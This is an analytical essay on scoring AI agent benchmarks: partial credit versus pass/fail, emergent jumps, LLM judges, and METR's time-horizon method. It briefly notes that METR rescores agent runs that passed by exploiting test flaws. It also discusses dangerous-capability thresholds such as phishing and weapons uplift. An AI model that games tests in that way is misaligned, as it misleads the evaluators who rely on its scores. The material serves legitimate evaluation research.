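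Scores also varied widely around that average. Across the five coding-agent configurations, 375 of the 633 failed runs earned some credit and 258 earned none. Given the average, the runs that earned credit must have met roughly half their items. One agent filled in a sales order after gathering the information for it, but reached its limit of 50 steps before saving. Another wrote all six requested files on its own machine but never finished putting them in the user's folder.

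The same calculation works for *TheAgentCompany* once the completion bonus is removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. The formula implies that it earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points on average, and about 26% of the points on tasks it failed. Because of the bonus, the published partial score is nine percentage points below the share of points earned.

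It is a mistake to compare one model's partial score with another's completion rate. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra under partial scoring, while the best pass/fail result in June 2026 was 20.6%. An average partial score of 72.6% could mean a completion rate anywhere from zero, if every run got about 73% of the way, to 72.6%, if every failed run earned nothing. The two figures therefore don't show that performance more than tripled within a few months. Working out how much of the difference is progress would require both scores for the same model.

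### Does partial credit make improvement look steadier?

In *WebArena-Pro*, partial credit mostly doesn't make the rise in scores more gradual. From the weakest agent to the strongest, the completion rate rises by 57.3 points and the partial score by 57.7. Partial credit raises the weakest agents' scores, but the climb from there is just as steep. One likely reason is that the tasks have too few items for a partial score to differ much from a binary one. A sample of 50 hand-annotated tasks had about 130 items, or 2.6 per task, and the prerequisite rule makes credit for some items depend on others.

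The contrast is larger in *MineExplorer*, by Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft. Its harder tasks combine two to four simpler ones, and the instructions leave out some prerequisites, such as making a tool before mining a block. Kimi K2.6 reached 25.1% of the milestones in these harder tasks and completed 1.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 55.0% of the milestones and completed 23.9% of the tasks. The stronger model reached about twice as many milestones and completed about 18 times as many tasks. One would expect this pattern from compounding errors, although the comparison is between different companies' models tested at one time, not successive versions of the same model.

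Binary scoring can also make progress look larger than it is. In *AI4AI-Bench*, 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, meaning that the agent made the repository's algorithm worse. As many as 57% of the attempts may therefore have beaten the original, but the average score was only 0.166 because most of the improvements were small compared with the distance to the optimum. The optimum is a demanding standard, though, since a perplexity of 1 would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no model can do.

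*Bank-World* allows partial credit, but its results are close to binary. Of 1,600 attempts, 812 scored zero, 658 scored full marks and only 130 fell in between. The published averages imply that those 130 earned about 0.93 each, so nearly all of them were close to passing. Results split this way because some requirements are mandatory. On every single-turn task, the agent scores zero unless it both reaches the right main decision and carries out the required actions. An agent that got steadily better at everything except obtaining approval would stay at zero until it learned to obtain approval, and then its score would jump, just as it would under binary scoring.

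This is a reasonable choice for a bank, which would not want an agent to earn credit for an unauthorised payment. But it means that a score may not reflect partial progress, even under partial-credit scoring.

### Where runs stop

An evaluator can see which part of a task went wrong from the separate checkpoints, but not from an average partial score. Rupawalla describes a task in which the agent settles the sale of a truck, repays the loan and arranges delivery of the title. Claude Opus 5.5 allocated the money correctly in all eight attempts but reported the status of the title correctly in only four. GPT-6.1 Sol reported the title status correctly in all eight attempts but allocated the money correctly in only two. Opus completed the whole task twice and Sol never did. A developer who saw only the completion rates would know that both models did badly, but not that they needed different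 fixes.

Across the single-turn tasks, agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of those 574, so they had difficulty carrying out decisions as well as making them.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a test on which binary scores would be nearly useless. The researchers gave ten models ten hacking challenges, each on its own virtual machine, with checkpoints such as finding a service, recovering a password and gaining a first foothold. In preliminary testing, no agent obtained any challenge's final flag, which proves full control of the machine. If the main runs went the same way, binary scoring would have given all ten models zero. Their partial-credit scores, based on checkpoints completed, ranged from 5% to 35%.

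Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, out of a maximum of 60. After that, some repeated commands that had already failed or started over, and others gained access as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to get administrator rights. The models are all well behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date. The early stall still affects how to read a checkpoint score, because an agent can earn a fair amount of credit without showing any sign that it could finish. One could estimate a completion rate too low to observe by multiplying the success rates of successive checkpoints, but this fails if there is a checkpoint that agents never pass.

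### Do rankings change?

Partial scores often separate models with equal completion rates. In *WebArena-Pro*, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a completion rate of 62.3%, but their partial scores are 75.0% and 73.5%. In the multi-turn half of *Bank-World*, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 each completed 73 of 200 attempts, but their average scores were 0.510 and 0.426. The averages differ because Gemini received partial credit on 31 attempts and Grok on 13.

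Partial credit reverses the ranking of some agents. Among three of the agents in the *WebArena-Pro* table, Claude Opus 4.7 completes the most tasks but has the lowest partial score, while Gemma4 26B A4B completes the fewest but has the highest. In *MineExplorer*, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 on the harder tasks (43.4% against 40.9%) but completed fewer of them (7.6% against 9.8%).

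None of these reversals is good evidence that one model gets further through tasks while another completes more of them. With one run on each of 300 tasks, a completion rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is close to the largest difference in completion rate among those three agents. The two GPT models differ by about 12 completed tasks out of some 550. Rupawalla found the multi-turn differences in *Bank-World* inconclusive once he allowed for uncertainty across all his comparisons. Both scores rank strong and weak models in much the same broad order.

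Partial credit seems more useful for comparing two versions of one agent. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) compared matching runs of an agent with and without a "skill", a written procedure for the kind of work involved. In 879 pairs, the agent failed both times, so the binary score did not change, but the partial score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. The gains and losses nearly balance, however, and ordinary variation between two runs of the same agent could have produced many of them.

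### Checkpoints that assume one route

Checkpoints are based on a particular way of doing the task, so an agent that finds another way may lose credit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from public write-ups of the hacking challenges. They acknowledge that a write-up may skip steps or describe only one of several solutions, so they used challenges with a single solution path, and they saw no alternative routes when they inspected runs by hand. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each goal has a unique sequence of subgoals, although an agent may still take detours between them.

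Both approaches make scoring fairer by limiting the tasks. They would work less well for open-ended projects, where finding a good route is part of the ability being tested.

A more general remedy is to define checkpoints by what the agent achieved, not how it did so. Al-Kaswan and colleagues check whether the agent gained access to the machine, whichever tool it used. In *MineExplorer*, programs check the state of the game, such as whether the agent has a certain item in its inventory. *WebArena-Pro* includes some checkpoints for actions, such as viewing the chat history, which could penalise an agent that learned the same fact elsewhere. For many checkpoints, however, a language model reviews the run when the automatic check fails, so an unexpected solution can still pass.

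Checkpoints can also be wrong, more often in longer tasks. Ju and colleagues had a group of language-model agents write tasks and milestones, then had people review each one. The reviewers accepted 89% of the tasks with one component but only 66% of those with four, and that fell to 27% when a single agent wrote the four-component tasks. Ju and colleagues removed the rejected tasks before testing any models. A developer who skipped the review would have a faulty test for about a third of the longest tasks, even if a group of agents wrote them.

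### Arbitrary weights and easy points

The weights used in partial-credit scoring can decide which agent ranks first. *AI4AI-Bench* gives 0.1 for matching the original algorithm and 1 for reaching the optimum. An agent that gets halfway from the original to the optimum on one task and produces nothing on another scores 0.55 and 0, for an average of 0.275. A second agent that matches the original on both tasks averages 0.1. If Chi and colleagues had set the original algorithm at 0.5 instead, the first agent would average 0.375 and the second 0.5. The ranking would reverse with no change in what the agents did, and no experiment could show that 0.1 is the right value.

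If one agent passes every checkpoint at least as often as another, it scores at least as high under any set of positive weights. The choice of weights can change their ranking only when each agent does better than the other on some checkpoint. In that case, an evaluator can try several weightings and report whether the ranking changes. Binary scoring also requires a judgment about what counts, because the test's designer must choose which conditions are necessary for success, and failing any one of them reduces the score to zero.

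The related complaint, that partial credit rewards easy steps, is harder to answer with a formula. Opening the fridge earns as much credit as putting the clean egg in the microwave, and in the hacking challenges many agents got through reconnaissance and little else. A rise in such a score may only mean that weak models have learned to take the obvious first steps. The weighting in *TheAgentCompany* helps if Xu and colleagues judged the importance of each checkpoint well. Ma and colleagues rewrote the subgoals of an existing science game because the originals were sparse and unevenly weighted. Publishing the success rate for each checkpoint would be more informative than either approach, since readers could see whether agents had also improved on the difficult steps.

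### Credit for doing nothing

Under some scoring rules, an agent can earn points by doing nothing. It satisfies checklist items such as "did not disclose confidential information", as well as any condition that was already true at the start. The mandatory requirements in *Bank-World* prevent this, because an agent that does nothing fails the requirement to complete the work and scores zero.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, by contrast, an agent that returns the repository unchanged should score about 0.1, since it has matched the original algorithm. Agents changed something in 263 of the 290 attempts. Given the 0.1 baseline, the average score of 0.166 is better read as a gain of about 0.07 over doing nothing. A reader who measured from zero would think the gain was more than twice as large. This isn't a flaw in the benchmark, because Chi and colleagues explain the scale openly.

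The simplest safeguard is to run an idle agent and publish its score. Qin and colleagues scored four runs in which the agent did no substantial work, and all four got zero. That is a small sample, but the check takes few resources.

### Judges that disagree

Many checkpoints need a judgement that a simple program can't make, so evaluators use a language model. How well this works depends heavily on the setup. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one model summarise each run and another decide which checkpoints it met. They measured agreement with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best pair of models reached 0.72, not far below the 0.78 between human raters, while the worst scored −0.33. Every pair that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries scored below zero, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence.

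In *WebArena-Pro*, the judge agreed with people on 89.5% of items overall, but agreement ranged from 83% to 97% depending on which model produced the run. An error rate of around 10% per item doesn't matter much when one agent scores 75% and another 17%, but it is another reason not to trust a difference of one or two points.

Rupawalla gives an example of such a difference. GPT-6.1 Sol and then Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the attempts, and they agreed on more than 96% of the criteria left to a language model. With Sol as judge, Opus had the highest average score on the multi-turn tasks. With Opus as judge, Gemini led Opus by 0.571 to 0.566. Neither judge put itself first, though both were among the models tested, which raises the suspicion of favouritism. Opus had the highest completion rate under both judges, so the binary result was more stable in this case.

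Qin and colleagues have tried to make judging more reliable by restricting what the language models may do. Their procedure has four stages:

1. People write general rules for what a valid checklist item looks like.
2. A language model applies the rules to each task's instructions and official tests. It sees no runs and no reference solution, and every item must quote the instructions word for word.
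3. A program rejects items whose quotations don't match or whose references to the official tests lead nowhere.
4. A different model reads the log of a run and answers yes, no or "abstain" for each item, where abstaining means that the log doesn't contain enough evidence.

The score is the number of yes answers divided by the number of yes and no answers. On 96 runs that people also rated, it matched their preferences between two runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% when the same judge gave each run a single overall mark. People agreed with each other only moderately about overall progress, and completely about individual items, though only 12 items had two ratings.

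The judge was also fairly consistent, with an agreement of about 0.9 across three repeated scorings. When Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence for an item with a plausible wrong value, the judge changed its answer from yes to no or "abstain" in 78% of cases and apparently still accepted the item in the other 22%. Scores from another company's model had a rank correlation of only 0.615 with the original judge's scores. A detailed checklist therefore helps, but the choice of judge still matters, and scores from different judges shouldn't be compared with each other.

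Even a better judge can't use evidence that the log never contained. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Qin and colleagues compared 74 pairs of runs, each pairing a successful and an unsuccessful run of the same task. In 58 pairs, both runs got the same score, and the judge abstained on 42% of the items. In one pair, both runs met every requirement in the bug description, and only the official tests showed that one of the repairs didn't work.

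## The view that completion is what matters and that some jumps are real

Two independent arguments support taking sudden jumps in completion rates seriously. The first is that unfinished work is often worth nothing. An attempted repair that leaves the bug in place is of little use to the person who reported it, even if the repair meets every item on a checklist. The second is that some jumps remain after researchers replace the pass/fail metric with a continuous one.

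### What unfinished work is worth

The value of unfinished work depends mostly on how much work it takes someone else to finish it. Suppose the sprint task takes a person five hours, and the agent does everything except one hour's work. If the person can see at once what is missing, the agent has saved four hours. If checking the agent's work takes two hours, it has saved two. If checking takes more than four hours, the person would have been faster without the agent. The agent meets the same share of checkpoints in all three cases.

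Completion is the better measure when nobody is available to finish what the agent started, or when checking its work takes nearly as much effort as doing the task. It is also better when a half-finished task leaves things worse than before, as when an agent cancels a customer's flight and never books the new one.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that the right measure depends on the user. They ask whether models trained on a small fixed budget will catch up with the most expensive ones, and find that the answer can change with the metric. They describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours of work and wants as much of it as possible to be right, a share that can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do at a tolerable error rate, and that length has no upper limit.

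Fogelson and colleagues compare such measures using a simple curve based on METR's results. On this curve, the tasks an agent completes half the time are five times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. The table applies the curve to two fixed tasks.

| Task length completed half the time | Completion rate, 1-hour task | Completion rate, 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 4.8% |
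| 2 hours | 64.5% | 8.4% |
| 4 hours | 76.7% | 14.3% |
| 8 hours | 85.7% | 23.3% |
| 16 hours | 91.6% | 35.5% |
| 32 hours | 95.2% | 50.0% |

Progress speeds up for someone with 32-hour projects but slows down for someone whose work comes in one-hour pieces, where the last doubling adds less than four points. The first column doubles throughout. All three columns describe the same agents, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that either kind of measure may be the one that matters.

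A completion rate can also understate a change in value. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point, but it fails a tenth as often, which matters a great deal to a firm that pays for every failure. The argument from value therefore supports choosing a measure to suit its use, and for many uses the right measure is completion of a particular task to a particular standard.

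### Harm, and how thresholds are worded

Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about danger. For some capabilities, they argue, most of the harm may come once a model crosses a fixed threshold, and further improvement matters much less. Their examples include:

- reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability;
- automating a phishing campaign;
- putting together a dangerous protocol from scattered biological information;
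- guiding a novice through key steps of work relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The wording of such a threshold affects which score can test for it. If the threshold is automating a phishing campaign, an evaluator can reasonably check whether the agent ran the whole campaign. But a model could guide a novice through key steps while scoring zero on every attempt to do the whole job alone. For a threshold based on that kind of help, an evaluator needs to know which steps the model can do, because a completion rate would not show the danger.

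An agent also doesn't need to complete attacks reliably to cause harm, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If an agent completes an attack in 2% of runs, its chance of at least one success in 100 tries (pass@100) is about 87%, assuming that the tries are independent and that no failure alerts the target. The harm could therefore come long before the agent is considered reliable, while its completion rate still looks negligible.

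Some kinds of harm have no obvious finishing line. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets a system can attack, the speed at which it exploits a weakness and its ability to adapt to defenders. They also consider a model that misbehaves in a share ε of test cases, where the harm from each case grows by a factor r per unit of time, so that the expected harm at time t is

H = ε × r^t

If the share of tasks that fail halves every year while the harm per failure triples, expected harm grows by half each year, even though pass/fail scores steadily improve.

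### Value can change suddenly and predictably

An ability can improve predictably even when its value jumps at a threshold. Suppose a shop will let an agent issue refunds without supervision once it fails in no more than 1% of runs. Four successive releases, six months apart, fail in 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of runs. The agent's value to the shop jumps with the fourth release, but anyone who had plotted the failure rate could have predicted the date a year earlier. The claims that the agent improved steadily and that it suddenly became useful are both correct.

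Competition can create thresholds too. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best, so a tiny improvement can move the whole reward from one company to another. They add that the expected reward is often what matters in advance, because luck affects how performance turns into rank. If a company's probability of winning rises gradually from 40% to 60%, its expected reward also rises gradually, even though it will either get the contract or not.

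This reply is strong when people can measure the failure rate before the threshold. The shop could extrapolate because its agent already succeeded most of the time. If an agent has never completed a task, there is no trend in completions to extrapolate, so a forecast has to rely on another measure of progress.

The argument from value therefore justifies calling a jump important. But showing that the ability itself changed abruptly requires evidence that the jump also appears in measures other than pass/fail scores.

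### Jumps that survived a change of metric

The main evidence comes from three studies of language models published between 2022 and 2026, none of which tested agents. The two oldest used models far behind current ones, but they still show what a change of metric can and can't do.

Wei and colleagues had good reason to doubt that anyone could predict these abilities. On Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design at 540 billion parameters.

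In an appendix, Wei and colleagues checked whether partial credit would remove the jumps. They scored three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes its answer, using every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words that an answer shares with the correct one. The scores still rose abruptly under every metric, so they concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain emergence in such tasks.

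The result is weaker than it sounds, because word overlap is a crude measure of how close an answer is to the correct one. Wei and colleagues left out two other tasks for this reason. In one, the model has to unscramble a word. An answer with one wrong letter shares no whole word with the target, so a partial-credit metric based on word overlap would give it no credit for being close.

A continuous metric can also show progress where there is none. As the first section described, the probability that models gave to correct answers rose with model size before accuracy did. But in the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probability of the wrong answers also rose. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1.

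An invented example shows how that can happen. A small model answers two questions with two options each, giving the correct option a probability of 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second. A larger model gives it 0.5 both times. The average error, −ln(probability), falls from 2.31 to 0.69 because the larger model is less confident, although it is no better at telling right from wrong. In the real data, the averages for right and wrong answers separated at around the size where accuracy rose substantially. Some of the improvement that accuracy seemed to hide may therefore have been better-judged uncertainty rather than growing skill, at least in these three tasks, one of which had only 32 questions.

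### A turning point in training

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pre-training loss, the average error at predicting the training text, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be as good as a larger one trained on less. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved copies during training and tested them on 12 English and Chinese datasets. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the model's size.

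On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

For the two exam collections, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Both showed the same turning point as accuracy. The Brier score did improve somewhat before then, but that improvement was no evidence of knowledge. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores

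(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

where lower is better. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 1 scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. It could halve its score just by admitting that it doesn't know. Before the turning point, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75.

This is good evidence that continuous metrics don't always reveal hidden progress. A reading test with a similar format improved steadily from the beginning, and the mathematics problems aren't multiple-choice, so the jumps probably don't just reflect models learning to handle multiple-choice questions at that point. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets are simply harder, but they did not test that explanation. They also didn't apply continuous metrics to the mathematics problems.

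What they found is also less dramatic than a jump. After the turning point, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell. If η is the loss at the turning point, they write performance above chance as

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss and f rises as L falls. This curve bends at η, but it doesn't have to leap.

The bend is still a problem for forecasting. With the amount of training text held fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

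L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the error that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. Setting L equal to η gives the size at which performance starts to rise:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Anyone who knows η can calculate this size in advance, but in these experiments the researchers learned η by training past it. They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four datasets, so nobody could have predicted the turning point from those scores. One laboratory also couldn't directly use another's value of η, because losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

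### Two clusters of training runs

The most recent of the three studies suggests that a jump can be real for an individual model while the odds of getting such a model change gradually. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model, varying only the random seed, which determines things like the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Most earlier studies had tested a single copy at each size.

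In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 copies of each model size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with relatively few in between, because some copies had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and others had not. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy, while the share of copies with at least 20% accuracy mostly grew gradually.

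Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a successful training run is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing some failures followed only by successes. That would look like a threshold at one particular size, although the chance of success rose by the same amount at each step.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether exact matching had created the clusters. They took the error on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over the test:

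error = average over answers of max(L₁, L₂, …, L_n)

where L_i is the prediction error on token i. This measure is continuous, and the two clusters remained. It is a demanding choice, though. An answer with 39 confident correct digits and one bad one gets a poor score, much as it would under pass/fail scoring, so the test removes the sharp cutoff but keeps most of the penalty for a single mistake.

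Their second experiment doesn't have this weakness. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small published model, reset its final attention layer and its output layer, and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The clusters also appeared in the ordinary prediction error, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The copies' errors on the training text as a whole were distributed smoothly around a single peak, so the split was specific to the task.

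Guessing on questions with four options would score about 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model didn't produce valid answers. The clusters therefore mainly separate copies that learned the answer format from copies that didn't. That is a real difference in ability, but a much smaller one than the difference between knowing and not knowing the material.

One result does look like an abrupt change in ability. In the addition experiment, no copy of the smallest models could handle the longer numbers, and the successful cluster appeared suddenly once models of a fixed width had three layers. Models below some minimum size seem to have been unable to learn the method, whatever the seed. The cluster appeared at a size well below the one at which most copies succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

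Together, the three studies refute the strong claim that pass/fail scoring creates every jump, but they don't show how common real jumps are. Agents are also harder to study than the models in these tests. A frontier developer can't afford to train 200 copies of a model, and an agent may fix a bad step later in the run, while a model that writes a wrong digit in these tests usually can't correct it.

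### A pass may not be a finished job

The argument from value depends on the assumption that a pass means the work is done. METR has tested this for software by comparing the results of automated tests with the judgement of people who know what a project needs. Each piece of work is a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that its maintainers can accept ("merge") or send back.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of gaps in its tests, bad formatting or poor quality. One agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks (±19 points). To count as mergeable, a change also had to have adequate tests of its own, proper documentation, correct formatting and readable code, all of which were pass/fail conditions.

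The sample was small, and METR's own staff reviewed it. For the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

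The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance was still 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

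Acceptance also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is much less certain. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. If the difference is real, a steep rise in test scores exaggerates how quickly the agents became useful.

These figures don't measure the most the agents could do. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The reviewers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and all five models are now old. But the tests were rarely too strict. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid repair.

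The maintainers also gave each change partial credit by estimating how far it had got towards being mergeable. Before any adjustment, acceptance was 34.9 points below the test score. When METR counted every change that was more than 80% of the way there as accepted, the gap fell to 23.8 points. About a third of the gap therefore came from near misses, which a developer might fix in one more round of review.

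Even the threshold for acceptance was unclear. The human-written changes averaged 90% progress, and about 85% of them were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, yet the maintainers turned down nearly a third. When reviewers disagree about work of this quality, a small improvement slightly raises the chance of acceptance instead of moving the work from worthless to finished, so its value rises more gradually than a single pass mark would suggest.

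The share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But many changes that would have failed the automated tests with the older model passed them with Opus 4, and maintainers rejected them only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. Even if acceptance is the right measure of value, the reasons for rejection showed progress that the acceptance rate did not reflect.

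## The view that pass/fail results should be pooled over tasks of different lengths

A pass/fail score on one task shows little more than when agents became able to do that task. If the evaluator had picked a slightly harder task, the score might have stayed at zero for another year. METR uses pass/fail results on many tasks, which take a skilled person from one second to about 30 hours. From these results it estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with results for 13 models released between 2019 and 2025.

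### From human times to a fitted curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning and security that take between a minute and about 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. The other seven, from the RE-Bench benchmark, are open-ended research problems of about eight hours each. METR (2026) released a larger version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks.

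METR measures how long a task takes by paying experienced professionals to attempt it under a timer. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, whereas an ordinary average would give 70. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks in the larger suite, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

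The agent then attempts each task about eight times, or six in the more recent procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers look for runs that passed the automatic test by exploiting a flaw in it and may rescore them, so an agent's horizon depends partly on what METR counts as cheating.

The RE-Bench problems have no natural end point. In one, the agent has to make a training script run as fast as possible, and the raw score is based on running time. METR counts the agent as passing if it did at least as well as the average person who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. For HCAST tasks with continuous scores, the pass mark is the target given to the human testers.

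Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the continuous scores instead of converting them to pass/fail. This roughly doubled the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think continuous scoring gets more information from the RE-Bench problems but overstates the ability of recent models, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

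Some tasks are variants of each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one. METR groups these into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The last stage is to fit a curve to the agent's passes and failures:

completion rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, or how fast the completion rate falls each time the task doubles in length. METR fits h and b separately for each agent, choosing the values that make the agent's actual results most probable.

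### An agent with a four-hour horizon

Suppose the fit gives h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the predicted completion rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%.

| Human time | Predicted completion rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b × log₂(h / t) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, which puts the 80% horizon at about 48 minutes, compared with four hours for the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of its four-hour tasks can therefore fail one in five of its 48-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues also found a fivefold gap between the two horizons, so the slope in this example is realistic.

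Published accounts of the method measure the slope in two ways. The curve above uses logarithms to base 2, but in a note of March 2026 METR gives the formula

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which is correct only if β is the slope in natural logarithms. To convert, one divides b by ln 2, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes β = 0.87. Anyone who put 0.6 straight into this formula would get an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, half the right answer.

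A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take about four hours for a person who is new to the project. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People who already know the project are also faster. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a task that METR rates at four hours might take a maintainer less than one.

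### Why pooling smooths out the jumps

An agent can complete 50% of tasks of some length without having a 50% chance on each one. METR reports that, of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Individual tasks can therefore go from failure to success quite abruptly as models improve.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a suite has ten tasks, of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512 minutes, and that an agent always passes tasks up to some length and always fails longer ones. If that length doubles with each release, each new agent passes one more task. The pass rate on each task jumps from 0% to 100%, but the average over the suite rises by ten points per release, because the jumps happen at different releases.

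A pooled score can still jump if there is a large gap in task lengths. Without the four tasks from 8 to 64 minutes, a model that can manage 4 minutes and one that can manage 64 both pass three of the remaining six tasks. The score stays the same for four releases, then rises when a model reaches 128 minutes. Fitting a curve doesn't solve the problem, because any horizon between 4 and 128 minutes would fit the results of every model in that range equally well.

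METR's suite had a gap of this kind. The single-step tasks were mostly 2 to 15 seconds long and the HCAST tasks mostly over 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap limited how well they could measure horizons in between. They also saw a sudden drop in completion rates at the boundary between the two collections, so task type as well as length may have affected the results there.

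Pooling also shows that progress on tasks of a given length is slower than the flips of single tasks suggest. To go from 10% to 90% on the fitted curve, an agent's horizon has to grow by

2 × ln 9 / b

doublings, which is about 7.3 when b = 0.6. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate, this takes more than four years. The formula p^n gave only about 4.5 halvings of the error rate, and so about 4.5 doublings of task length, for the same rise on a single task. Averaging over tasks of the same length but different difficulty would stretch the rise in this way. So an evaluator who tracks a hundred four-hour tasks would see a long climb, even if an evaluator who tracks only one of them sees a jump.

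### When the best agents reach the end of the suite

The method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier, and it looked like a jump on a chart of horizons.

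METR's March 2026 note shows how much such an estimate depends on a few results. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In the note, METR then tests other changes to the analysis.

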